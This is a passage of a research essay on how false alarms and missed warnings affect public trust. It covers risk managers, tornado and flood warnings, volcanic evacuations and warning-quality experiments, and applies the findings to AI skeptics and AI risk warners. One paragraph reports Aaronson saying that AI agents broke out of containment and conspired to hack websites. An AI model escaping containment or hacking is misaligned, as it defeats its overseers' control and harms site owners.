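To compare the two errors directly, Eiser and White assumed that people are "intuitive detection theorists" who judge risk managers roughly as signal detection theory would, even if they don't know its terms. The theory considers how well a manager tells danger from safety (discrimination ability) and which of the two the manager tends to assume (response bias). Their model adds openness, and predicts that people will trust a manager more when the manager decides correctly, assumes danger rather than safety, or discloses rather than conceals.

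In the experiment, 64 people rated how each of eight events at a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers, on a scale from −3 to +3. The events were a disclosed and a concealed version of each of four outcomes: hit, miss, false alarm and all clear. In the disclosed false alarm, "Management shut down operations and warned local residents of an incident at the plant", but the cause was only a faulty warning system. In the concealed one, managers evacuated employees over a suspected fire and never told the neighbors. In the disclosed miss, which was much more serious, managers admitted in a press statement that "it was wrong to ignore signs of storage tank corrosion", which had led to a toxic release.

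| Events compared | Average change in trust | Difference | F(1, 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers assumed danger (hits, false alarms) or safety (all clears, misses) | +0.37 or about −0.96 | 1.33 | 106.31 |
| Managers disclosed or concealed the event | +0.22 or −0.80 | 1.02 | 73.42 |
| Managers were correct (hits, all clears) or incorrect (misses, false alarms) | −0.19 or −0.39 | 0.20 | 2.75, not significant |

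The F value compares a difference with the random variation in people's answers, so a high F is hard to explain by chance. Whether a source leaned toward danger and whether it was open both had large effects on trust, but whether it was right had almost no effect.

The working paper gives the average for all clears and misses as −1.96, which must be a misprint for −0.96. Every row of the table covers the same eight events, so the midpoint of the two averages should be the same in every row. It is −0.29 for both disclosure and correctness. In the first row, it is about −0.30 using −0.96 and −0.80 using −1.96. The misprint doesn't affect the F values or the conclusions.

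Correctness mattered so little because false alarms did surprisingly well. A disclosed false alarm raised trust more than a disclosed hit did. When managers concealed what happened, a false alarm left trust roughly unchanged, while the other three outcomes lowered it, with a miss lowering it by far the most. People were fairly tolerant of a disclosed miss, even though it involved a toxic release.

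These results imply that misses averaged at least a point and a half lower than false alarms on a scale that spans six points. False alarms did better than hits whether or not managers disclosed them, and false alarms and hits together averaged +0.37, so false alarms alone must have averaged more than that. Misses and false alarms together averaged −0.39, so misses must have averaged below about −1.15. These results don't give a penalty ratio, because false alarms carried no penalty on average.

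A false alarm might raise trust more than a hit partly because a hit also reveals that something at the plant was dangerous, while a false alarm shows residents only that the managers take no chances. *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006), the journal article that followed, reports two experiments with the eight types of event and calls the rise in trust the "False Alarm Effect". White and Eiser explain that people use a decision to infer what kind of manager they are dealing with, and that some decisions are more informative than others.

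The wording also explains part of the gap. The disclosed false alarm was a machine's fault and did the neighbors very little harm, whereas the disclosed miss released poison after managers ignored visible corrosion. A fairer test would compare two equally careless errors, such as a manager ignoring signs of corrosion and a manager ordering an evacuation after misreading a gauge. Part of the gap would probably remain, since a miss by definition means the bad thing happened.

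In a later experiment, participants rated their general trust in doctors, plant managers and computer support staff before and after reading about particular cases. When one doctor wrongly judged a situation safe, trust in that doctor fell considerably, and trust in doctors as a group also fell, though by less. If the same is true of AI commentators, one skeptic's false reassurance could reduce trust in other skeptics, including those who never agreed with it.

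### Whether caution always earns trust

Eiser and White report much the same pattern for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and the licensing of new drugs. White and Johnson ran the broadest test, pooling seven studies from two research teams. All three qualities in the model mattered, and together they explained 43% of the variation in trust on average. The effects depended little on the hazard, the method or the team.

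That test supports the model but makes the False Alarm Effect look less secure. Discrimination ability mattered across the seven studies, so the plant experiment was unusual in finding that correctness made so little difference. Earlier work had also led White and Johnson to expect that some qualities, such as openness, would matter more in combination with others, but these interactions were "weak and contradictory". The claim that an openly admitted false alarm raises trust depends on such an interaction. The simpler claims, that people prefer cautious managers and that they prefer open ones, have much better support.

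Research on automated aids shows a milder version of the preference. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a paper on pill-recognition software, both errors lower users' trust in such systems, but false alarms typically lower it less than misses do. With pills, the reason is that a miss can send a patient home with the wrong drug, while a false alarm makes the pharmacist check a bottle again.

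If people tolerate false alarms because they usually do little harm, their preference for assuming danger should weaken or reverse when a false alarm does serious harm. Eiser and White suggested police shootings as a test, since an officer who mistakes an innocent person for a suicide bomber may kill that person. White, Cohrs and Göritz (2007), in *The police officer's terrorist dilemma*, gave 1,153 members of the public scenarios in which an officer did or did not shoot a suspect, who turned out to be armed or unarmed. People placed more trust in officers who decided correctly, and also in officers who decided to shoot. On average, people still preferred assuming danger, even when a false alarm could kill an innocent person.

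The preference for shooting depended on how bad the outcome was, which the researchers varied by, for instance, giving the suspect a bomb or only a knife. It also depended on how far people favored a tough stance on terrorism, measured with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. Among people who scored low, officers lost no trust for failing to prevent a minor attack, although civilians died. Among people who scored high, trust was positive even when police had shot an unarmed suspect by mistake. If low scorers did penalize that mistake, their penalty ratio for minor attacks would be zero. For high scorers, the ratio again couldn't be calculated, because there would be no penalty for the mistaken shooting to divide by.

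Criminal trials are a more natural place to look for a reversal, because the law treats a false conviction (a false alarm) as worse than a false acquittal (a miss). *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) analyzed national surveys of more than 12,000 people and found that a majority of Americans consider the two errors equally bad, while a sizeable minority think false acquittals are worse. The surveys didn't measure trust in the judges who make these errors, so they can't be used to calculate a penalty ratio. They do suggest that an institution's official preference between errors is a poor guide to its public's.

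### The same error by different sources

The source of an error can matter as much as the type of error. Dawson, Bista and colleagues (2025), in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, ran three experiments with 2,951 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant read descriptions of three sources: a public health agency, a fictional fringe news site skeptical of the mainstream, and a fictional sports blog called Hattrick, which served as the neutral source. Most then read a story in which one source confidently made a very inaccurate health claim and later retracted it. A control group read about the Academy Awards instead. Everyone then rated all three sources on a seven-point scale.

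In the first and third experiments, the error concerned BNH, a chemical in food. The second used a real one from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) questioned whether masks worked and then recommended them to all Americans. The researchers attributed the same mistake to each source in turn.

| Experiment | Source that erred | Trust in the control group | Trust after the error | Fall |
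|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: BNH | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 5.10 | 4.71 | 0.39 |
| 1: BNH | National Beacon, a fringe site | 3.24 | 2.42 | 0.82 |
| 1: BNH | Hattrick | 3.95 | 2.36 | 1.59 |
| 2: masks | CDC | 5.08 | 4.74 | 0.34 |
| 2: masks | National Beacon | 3.22 | 2.43 | 0.79 |
| 2: masks | Hattrick | 3.18 | 2.48 | 0.70 |
| 3: BNH | A state health department | 5.22 | 3.90 | 1.32 |
| 3: BNH | Today News, a fringe site | 4.40 | 2.95 | 1.45 |

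The sports blog lost about four times as much trust as the FDA for the same error about BNH, and about twice as much as the CDC for the same error about masks. High initial trust can't fully explain the federal agencies' smaller losses, because the state health department started slightly above both and still lost 1.32 points. Familiarity may explain more. Americans have had years to form a view of the FDA, so one more story changes it little, whereas participants knew the health department only from a short description that left out the state's name. The third experiment also differed in presenting every source as sharing the participant's politics. Many participants had presumably already heard about the CDC's reversal on masks, so their trust would have reflected it before the experiment began.

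This study measures how the penalty for an error varies with the source. It does not compare misses with false alarms, because everyone in a given experiment who read about an error read about the same one. Any comparison of AI skeptics with risk warners would still need to account for differences between sources. If the skeptics in a sample were famous professors and the risk warners were little-known bloggers, the bloggers might lose several times as much trust for reasons unrelated to false alarms.

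No source gained trust when another made an error, whether it was one of the three main sources or one of the more than 18 others that participants rated, from Reuters to their local church. The other sources often lost trust too. When the state health department erred in the third experiment, trust in Today News fell from 4.40 to 4.00 and trust in Hattrick from 4.55 to 3.96. This did not happen in the experiment about masks. Dawson and colleagues suggest that people who hear about one bad source may become warier of all of them.

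In a dispute about AI, a source's error might still benefit its rivals. In these stories only one source had made the mistaken claim, and nobody had publicly bet against it. Barnett, however, had bet against Caplan from the start, so the exam result that made Caplan's bet look bad also counted in Barnett's favor. Dawson and colleagues also found one hint of competition, which was that the more politicized people thought the health agency was, the less they trusted it and the more they trusted the fringe site. That is only a correlation, and people may call a source political because they already distrust it.

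### From plant managers to AI commentators

The managers in Eiser and White's experiments have a duty to protect the people nearby. When they shut down a plant unnecessarily, they show that they put residents' safety ahead of production, and the company pays most of the cost. AI commentators have no such duty and rarely suffer from their own false alarms. Any student who gave up radiology because of Hinton's forecast bore the consequences alone. People harmed by a false alarm have much less reason to admire the caution behind it.

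Eiser and White expect people to suspect bias when a company stands to profit from an activity that endangers others. By that reasoning, a false reassurance about AI should reduce trust in the head of a chip company more than in an academic with nothing to sell. Someone who warns of risks and raises money or wins an audience by frightening people should likewise get less credit for caution than a plant manager does.

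For many predictions about AI, neither answer is more cautious than the other. Caplan and Barnett, for example, disagreed about what grades AI would get on exams, and neither prediction protected anyone from harm. In such cases, the preference for caution gives no reason to expect listeners to penalize one error more than the other, unless they find the AI's ability itself alarming. The preference should apply best to claims about harm, such as Brundage's warning of a very serious incident in 2025.

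A plant manager can keep the neighbors from ever learning about an incident, but a commentator's published prediction is already public. The commentator can only deny having made it, reinterpret it or stop mentioning it. If audiences react to this as they did to concealment by the plant's managers, a skeptic who never acknowledges a false reassurance should lose the most trust, and a risk warner who openly admits a false alarm should lose the least. In the plant experiment, disclosure made a difference of about a point of trust, not much less than the difference between assuming danger and assuming safety. A fair comparison of the two camps therefore has to record who admitted their errors, since some writers on AI have done so. Admitting an error doesn't prevent all loss of trust, however. In the study by Dawson and colleagues, every source that made an error corrected it and still lost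 trust.

People's predictions of how a story would change their trust also differ from how real events change it. Participants in the plant experiment were predicting their reactions to hypothetical incidents. By chance, Eiser and other colleagues had surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and they questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear plants had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones. The survey measured support for nuclear power, not trust in particular managers. Even so, if the worst accident in the industry's history changed opinion only modestly, one wrong forecast about AI may have very little effect on how much regular readers trust a commentator.

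All these experiments measure how people react to a single error from each source. Eiser and White cite the boy who cried wolf, and expect people to tolerate one false alarm but not several in a row. People who warn of a risk and announce a new date each time the old one passes could quickly exhaust that tolerance, so the False Alarm Effect is most informative about the first failed warning.

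## What repeated false alarms and missed events do to trust in warnings

Most sources that warn of danger do so repeatedly, so their audiences can judge them by their record of errors. Tornado warnings are the best-studied example. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) report in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that forecasters warn of about seven in ten American tornadoes, but about three in four National Weather Service warnings are false alarms. For every 100 tornadoes, that is about 70 hits, 30 misses and 210 false alarms.

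Forecasters summarize such a record with two ratios. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado follows (210 of 280, or 75%). The missed-event ratio is the share of tornadoes that strike without a warning (30 of 100, or 30%). Many forecasters worry that so many false alarms cause a cry-wolf effect, in which people believe warnings less, or act on them less, because earlier ones were false.

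### Trust falls with both errors

Much of the research on tornado warnings covers only false alarms, not missed events. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied both in a large survey of people in tornado-prone parts of the United States. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013) used an internet survey of 4,006 people for an earlier conference paper with the same title.

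In a survey, people who thought the Weather Service often raised false alarms or often missed tornadoes trusted it less. Those with less trust were also less willing to protect themselves when they read a hypothetical warning. *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) reports that residents of areas with more errors of either kind also perceived more of them. Actual errors therefore seem to make people perceive more errors, which lowers their trust and then their stated willingness to protect themselves.

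Both penalties therefore exist for tornado warnings, but neither the abstract of the 2015 paper nor Kotani and colleagues' summary ranks them or gives a penalty ratio.

Even a direct comparison of the two effects could be misleading, because the ratios have different denominators. With the figures above, one more missed tornado raises the missed-event ratio by one percentage point, but raising the false-alarm ratio by one point takes about 12 more false alarms. If a survey found that a one-point rise in either ratio lowered trust by the same amount, a single miss would still lower trust in the Weather Service about 12 times as much as a single false alarm.

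### Whether people stop taking shelter

The most worrying evidence links false alarms to deaths and injuries. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analyzed more than 20,000 tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher. False alarms affected casualties about as much as how early the warning came. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

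For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within a month of 17 weather events and asked whether they had protected themselves, which casualty figures don't show. People were less likely to have done so in counties with higher false-alarm ratios. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

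Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. The interviews also provide almost no evidence about misses, because only one of the 17 events was a tornado that forecasters had missed. That tornado, in the Bronx, produced 17 interviews.

Lim and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado alert. The sample was large, but the ratios were poor measures of what people had experienced. The average participant lived in a county with about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one tornado more or less could change the ratio by eight percentage points. The ratio was 100% for about 30% of participants. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in such data.

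Unexpectedly, survey respondents who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to report taking action. Each extra percentage point in the perceived false alarm ratio was associated with about 1% higher odds of reporting action. Acting on warnings may lead people to perceive more false alarms, because someone who spends half an hour in a closet while nothing happens is likely to remember the false alarm, whereas someone who ignored the warning may never learn whether a tornado came.

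Others have cited LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment at the University of Washington as evidence both for and against a cry-wolf effect. PreventionWeb describes it as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. Lim and colleagues list it as evidence against the effect, because lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly change compliance with winter-weather warnings. Both can be right if false alarms make people somewhat less likely to heed warnings, but a modest reduction in false alarms does little to reverse that. Stating the probability of bad weather did increase trust and compliance, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

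People who trust a warning may still fail to take shelter. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes in Georgia. Most of the dead had lived in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had no safe place to go. Measuring trust only by how many people sheltered would wrongly suggest that these residents did not believe the warnings.

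These studies make a cry-wolf effect likely, but not large enough to appear everywhere. Three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms, and many people still act on the warnings. When Lim and colleagues asked how a false alarm would change people's behavior, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. Many people seem to penalize a false alarm by checking the next warning before acting on it.

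### Why people underestimate false alarms

People can't consciously blame a source for an error they don't notice, and those who live with tornado warnings notice few of the false alarms. Participants in the surveys by Lim and colleagues estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, while the official ratio averaged about 87%, and the two were almost uncorrelated (about 0.01). In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas.

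Part of the reason is that the Weather Service broadcasts its warnings widely but has no routine way of telling people afterwards that no tornado touched down, or why. Another part is that a warning is officially false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or after the warning expires, but a resident who sees wrecked roofs in the next town is unlikely to think of it as a false alarm.

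People also disagree about whether forecasters are to blame for false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm is, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and some of them suspected lies. A further 2% said false alarms don't exist, at least for tornadoes. The same failed warning might therefore greatly reduce one listener's trust in a forecaster without affecting another's.

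People who trusted their local weather providers more perceived fewer false alarms. This makes the survey by Ripberger and colleagues harder to interpret, since some respondents may have remembered more errors because they already distrusted the Weather Service.

Near misses also make the effect of false alarms harder to judge. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes and colleagues, 2007) argues that the official ratio misstates the number of false alarms, and questions the assumption that false alarms make people less responsive. A tornado that passes a few miles away can support the forecaster's credibility by showing that the danger was real, but it can also teach people that they will be fine. In surveys by Lim and colleagues, 21% of people asked why they had not acted during a past tornado cited an earlier experience that suggested they weren't in danger, compared with 11% who said they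 had not believed the alert.

A false alarm may also come as a relief. Participants reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no significant change in anger. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in the Kyushu region of Japan, had similar results: people felt more at ease after a false alarm, and their perceived false-alarm ratio again bore no relation to the actual one. People who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, but the effect was weaker among those who felt positive about false alarms.

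People in Carnation, Washington, had less reason to feel that way about their false alarms, because there was no storm nearby to make the warnings seem reasonable. Nautilus reports that a crew working on the town's dam-warning system accidentally set off a siren for more than 40 minutes. It was the first of eight false alarms in four years, and they left people anxious and less inclined to believe the siren. According to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), agencies can reduce skepticism by being open with the public, but warnings still become less effective over time for hazards with many false alarms.

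Some failed predictions about AI resemble tornado warnings where the tornado touched down just outside the warned area. McLau's forecast that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 was about nine months early, and a listener could reasonably treat it as a near miss. A warning of catastrophe whose deadline passes with no sign of the danger is more like the siren in Carnation.

### How a miss changes the response to the next warning

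A false alarm gives people a reason to ignore the next warning, but a miss can make them take it more seriously. Kotani and colleagues describe a survey in which Okumura and others asked people affected by a 1999 landslide disaster in Hiroshima how likely they would be to suffer damage if they received an evacuation advisory. Their estimates fell after a false alarm and rose after a hit or a miss, and people with higher estimates were more willing to evacuate.

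This makes sense if people learn about both the hazard and the authorities. After a landslide without a warning, residents know that landslides are dangerous and that the authorities are slow to warn them. If those authorities then issue an advisory, the danger is probably serious. By contrast, in the survey by Ripberger and colleagues, people who perceived more missed tornadoes had less trust and were therefore less willing to act. Both surveys used hypothetical warnings, so neither establishes what people do after a real miss.

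Kotani and colleagues compared damage across 127 municipalities affected by Japan's 2018 floods. They found more deaths, injuries and property losses where the false-alarm ratio was higher, but no clear effect of the missed-event ratio. This suggests that false alarms weakened people's response to warnings more than misses did. But the result is tentative, because the researchers had to estimate each municipality's record of earlier warnings from figures for four whole prefectures during the same 2018 floods.

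Frequent warnings also change what people infer from silence. In an experiment by Oikawa and Katada, summarized by Kotani and colleagues, frequent advisories increased evacuation at first, but the effect faded. When a source that usually warned issued no advisory, participants took the silence as a reason not to evacuate. Such a source can do more harm when it misses an event, because its audience treats silence as a sign of safety.

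Misses can be partial too. In August 2023 a tornado struck Knox County, Tennessee, without a tornado warning. Ellis, Corey and colleagues (2026) note in *Tornadoes Without Warning* that forecasters had issued several thunderstorm warnings and, hours earlier, a tornado watch, which means that conditions could produce a tornado. Officially this was a miss, but a resident who had heard about the watch might give the forecasters some credit. Someone who called an AI breakthrough unlikely might hope for similar leniency if it happened, but should not if they had called it impossible.

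If people react to AI as the Hiroshima residents reacted to landslides, a skeptic's false reassurance could make the public more willing to believe anyone who warns about AI. A survey that measured only trust in the skeptic would miss this effect.

### What people will pay for imperfect warnings

Surveys of real disasters can't easily show whether people penalize an error more than its consequences justify, because those consequences differ from person to person. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, fixed the monetary costs in a laboratory experiment with 207 participants. Each person received $25 and faced a known chance, from 10 to 50%, of drawing a black ball. A black ball cost them $20 unless they had paid $5 for protection.

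Participants could first offer money for a hint about the ball's color. The hint came from an imaginary gremlin chosen at random from a group whose makeup participants knew. Honest gremlins told the truth. Adding gremlins who always said "black" created false alarms, and adding gremlins who always said "white" created misses.

For someone who cares only about average winnings, the hint is worth

min(c, πL) − [π(1 − m)c + (1 − π)fc + πmL],

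or nothing if this is negative. Here π is the chance of a black ball, c is the $5 cost of protection, L is the $20 loss, m is the share of black balls that the hint misses, and f is the share of white balls that trigger a false alarm. The first term is the average cost of the best decision without a hint. The bracket adds up the average costs with one, which are protection after a hit, needless protection after a false alarm, and the full loss after a miss.

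| Chance of a black ball | Value of a perfect hint | Value if 20% of white balls trigger a false alarm | Value if the hint misses 20% of black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

When black balls are rare, a tendency to raise false alarms does more total damage than an equal tendency to miss black balls, because there are many more white balls that can be mistaken for black. This is true even though each miss does far more damage than each false alarm. Misses do more total damage when black balls are common.

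Participants did not adjust their offers enough for this. On average they weighed the costs of the two errors about equally, as the payoffs required, but they made opposite mistakes when black balls were rare and when they were common. When black balls were rare, they overpaid by about 61 cents for hints prone only to false alarms. When black balls were common, their offers did not fall enough as the cost of misses rose. Ugarov and colleagues think that many participants did not distinguish between the two errors.

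Participants also doubted hints that had to be true when the opposite hint could be false. If a group contains honest gremlins and ones who always say "black", the hint "white" must be true. Yet 28% of participants paid for protection after such a hint, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest. When the only dishonest gremlins always said "white", the hint "black" was certain to be true, but participants put the chance of a black ball at only about 62% on average.

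If audiences treat commentators the same way, an error in one type of statement will also reduce belief in other types. Marcus's reassurance about mathematics was wrong, and that could weaken Marcus's warnings about the use of unreliable AI in war. The experiment can't show how large this penalty would be, because participants knew the error rates from the start and so were never let down by a source they trusted.

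### Evacuations and eruptions

A missed volcanic eruption can do far more harm than a false alarm. In 1976 officials evacuated more than 70,000 people from around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, and the large eruption they feared never came. In 1985 an eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia set off mudflows that killed more than 20,000 people, most of them in the town of Armero, which officials had not evacuated.

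The people evacuated in Guadeloupe lost months of normal life, but they could go home. Defenders of that evacuation can argue that the volcano was dangerous even though it did not devastate the island, while there is no comparable defense for leaving people in Armero. In such cases, a miss would probably do more lasting harm to a reputation than a false alarm. But these two cases are poor evidence of how heavily audiences penalize misses relative to false alarms, because the errors harmed such different numbers of people.

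Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, compared the financial costs of false alarms and missed eruptions. For Whakaari, a New Zealand volcano where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a catastrophe costing $20 million. The average miss therefore costs $4 million, as much as eight false alarms. On these assumptions, a computer model that forecasts eruptions from seismic data would have cut total costs at Whakaari by 36%. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, forecasts could have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms.

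These calculations leave out reputation and assume that people act on every alert. After 40 false alarms, volunteers might well stop responding. Officials at Ontake could close the trails to the summit, which would keep hikers away whether or not they believed the forecast. Ardid and colleagues accept that a more cautious system pays off only if its operators can maintain public compliance and trust.

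### When each error costs more

A single miss should reduce trust in a source more than a single false alarm when the harm is severe and a warning would have let people escape it. The difference should be greatest where false alarms do little harm and the source explains them, or where near misses show that the danger was real. A forecaster who told a town's residents they were safe before a disaster would lose even more trust than one who said nothing, because the residents could blame the forecaster's words for their decision to stay.

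False alarms can do more damage when they are frequent, require burdensome action and people can opt out of them. People who stop listening also miss accurate warnings. Ugarov and colleagues mention the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. Its operators had switched off the general alarm because they "did not want people woke up at 3 a.m. from false alarms".

The Weather Service is in the same position as the forecaster who was quick to warn. Its false alarms outnumber its misses seven to one, so misses account for most of the lost trust only if each miss reduces trust more than seven times as much as a false alarm does. For warnings about AI, much would depend on what people have to do in response. Reading another alarming forecast takes almost no effort, but a government that halts a profitable industry because of a false alarm has a much stronger reason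 to hold it against whoever issued it.

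## Why errors about AI are hard for audiences to notice and score

Residents greatly underestimate how many tornado warnings were false, even though it is clear when a warning expires whether a tornado touched down. Claims about AI rarely have such clear outcomes. The forecaster may have given no date, people may disagree about whether the predicted thing happened, and people harmed by a wrong forecast may never learn that it harmed them. Audiences can't penalize errors they don't notice, so these obstacles affect the relative penalties for false reassurance and false alarms if they hide one kind of error better than the other.

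### Claims without deadlines

Someone who warns of a danger without giving a date can always tell critics that it hasn't happened yet. A skeptic who says that AI will never understand language is much easier to challenge once a machine appears to understand it. The skeptic can reply that the machine doesn't really understand, but must support this with an argument about what the machine did, which listeners can compare with what they see on their own screens.

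Vague deadlines also make errors harder to notice. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) ran four experiments on forecasts of natural events, such as floods and volcanic eruptions, that gave a range instead of a single figure. People judged a range accurate if the outcome fell inside it or on its edge, and paid little attention to how far the outcome was from the forecaster's "most likely" value. If people judge dates the same way and dangerous AI arrives in year 29, a risk warner who said "five to 30 years, probably ten" and a skeptic who said "25 to 100 years, probably 60" will both look right. Musk's deadline of "10 years at most" was unusually tight.

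Distant deadlines also let a disagreement go on for years without either side being proved wrong. In the 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to human survival, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, changed neither group's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on the questions that have already resolved, so those results didn't settle the disagreement either. Casual readers have little hope of telling which group is more accurate when careful scoring hasn't shown a difference.

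### Criteria that move

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that in 2006 even very skeptical computer scientists could have said what would make them panic about AI. Two of the signs were AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, up to and including the Millennium Prize problems. Aaronson wrote in September 2026 that these things had now happened. He complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that AI will do something, then say after it does that no one ever denied it. They then name a new feat that would change their minds, and do the same again when AI achieves it.

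Aaronson's remedy is to imagine sending the latest news back 20 years and ask whether one would have agreed then that it looked like the start of runaway AI progress. This sets the criterion before the result is known. Aaronson concludes that he was wrong by that test, and says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted AI doom, was right about what civilization's greatest challenge would be. So some skeptics do concede. Aaronson doesn't name or count those who don't, so his post is a well-placed observer's impression and can't show how common they are.

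Skeptics reasonably reply that AI can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. People choose tests that work on humans. A person who can multiply five-digit numbers has almost always learned the procedure, but the model that Marcus reviewed seemed to get most of these problems right without having learned it. The Millennium Prize problems may have misled people in the same way, if they assumed that a machine able to solve one could also do almost everything else. Aaronson says he still unloads the dishwasher and calls the transformation "wildly unevenly distributed."

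The reply is reasonable, but it only defends beliefs about what the test measured. Anyone who predicted that no AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem before 2050 was wrong, even if the problem measured less than everyone thought. A skeptic who revises their views honestly will admit that the prediction failed and will say, before any AI takes the next test, what that test is supposed to show.

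The details of an AI result usually leave room to argue about what the AI achieved. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. OpenAI's model proved that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid, but the case with no force is still open. The proof built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered. Someone determined to say that AI hadn't "really" solved the problem could cite either the open case or the earlier work.

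People who warn about AI risk can loosen their criteria after the fact. Brundage's forecast for 2025 was about AI *capable* of a very serious incident. When no such incident came, a defender could say that the capability existed but nobody had used it, or could call a smaller incident "very serious". But AI has passed one test after another while large disasters have been scarce, so skeptics about AI's abilities have had more occasions to raise the bar.

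### Harm that nobody can trace

When someone wrongly says that AI has stalled, the harm consists mostly of things people failed to do, such as learning a different skill or writing a safety rule in time. These omissions are harder to notice than the casualties of a tornado that strikes without warning, after which reporters ask the forecasters what went wrong. Aaronson says he no longer has any clue what to tell his graduate students about their careers. Some of them might have chosen another field if they had heard a better forecast five years earlier, but they can't know whether they would have, and they have no particular skeptic to blame.

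Even a large harm can be impossible to trace to individuals. Suppose 10,000 workers skip retraining because they have heard that AI has stalled, and retraining would have cut each worker's chance of losing their job from 40% to 35%. About 4,000 of them lose their jobs, including about 500 who would have kept their jobs if they had retrained. No one can tell which 500, so newspapers can't identify a victim of the false reassurance to interview.

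A false alarm about AI can have a more visible victim than false reassurance, whereas the reverse is usually true of storms. A doctor who gave up radiology because of Hinton knows whose advice it was and can look up what radiologists earn. Other harms from false alarms are harder to see. If Huang is right that critics scare people away from investing in AI, the losses are products that nobody built, which are as invisible as preparation that never happened.

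Some evidence from another field suggests that it matters whom an error hurts. In *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, Rude and Shaddy (2024) found that the mistakes people want a policy to prevent differ from the mistakes they want someone to fix afterwards. They explain the difference partly by whether a mistake harms "good actors", such as people who are punished undeservedly. Workers who believed a false reassurance would also be good actors, but an audience can't sympathize with them unless it can identify them.

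This protects people who make wrong claims about AI's abilities much more than people who make wrong claims about its safety. If a commentator said that an AI system was harmless and it then killed people, the victims would be identifiable, as the victims at Armero were.

### How people grade forecasts

Even when an audience notices the outcome, it still has to decide how wrong the forecaster was, and lay people's judgments of this differ greatly from Brier scores. The experiments on this used ball games, elections, stocks and dice, never AI, so applying their results to AI skeptics and people who warn about AI risk is an extrapolation.

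The first bias is that people trust a forecaster more for giving a high probability, even before anyone knows the outcome. Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince ran eight studies in which people reacted to a forecaster who gave either a 70% or a 30% chance of an event, such as a team winning a basketball game, a stock rising or a book finding a publisher. According to *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), people thought the 70% forecaster was more confident and trustworthy, had done more research and had made a more accurate forecast. Yet a 30% chance that team A will win is also a 70% chance that team B will. According to the abstract quoted in *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence*, people focus on the event the forecaster named and forget its opposite, so they mistake a low probability for low confidence in the forecast.

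By this logic, someone who gives superhuman AI an 80% chance by 2030 will seem more competent than someone who gives it 20%, although both forecasts are equally far from 50%. That favors people who expect rapid progress over skeptics, but it doesn't favor everyone who warns about AI risk, because many of them think a catastrophe is unlikely but too terrible to ignore. Their forecast of "a 10% chance of catastrophe" should make a poor impression. A skeptic can avoid giving a low number by saying "a 90% chance that AI will not cause a catastrophe", but someone trying to warn people can't use that wording because it sounds reassuring.

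Some listeners may be less swayed by confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. Specialists may therefore receive a hedged forecast better than television audiences do.

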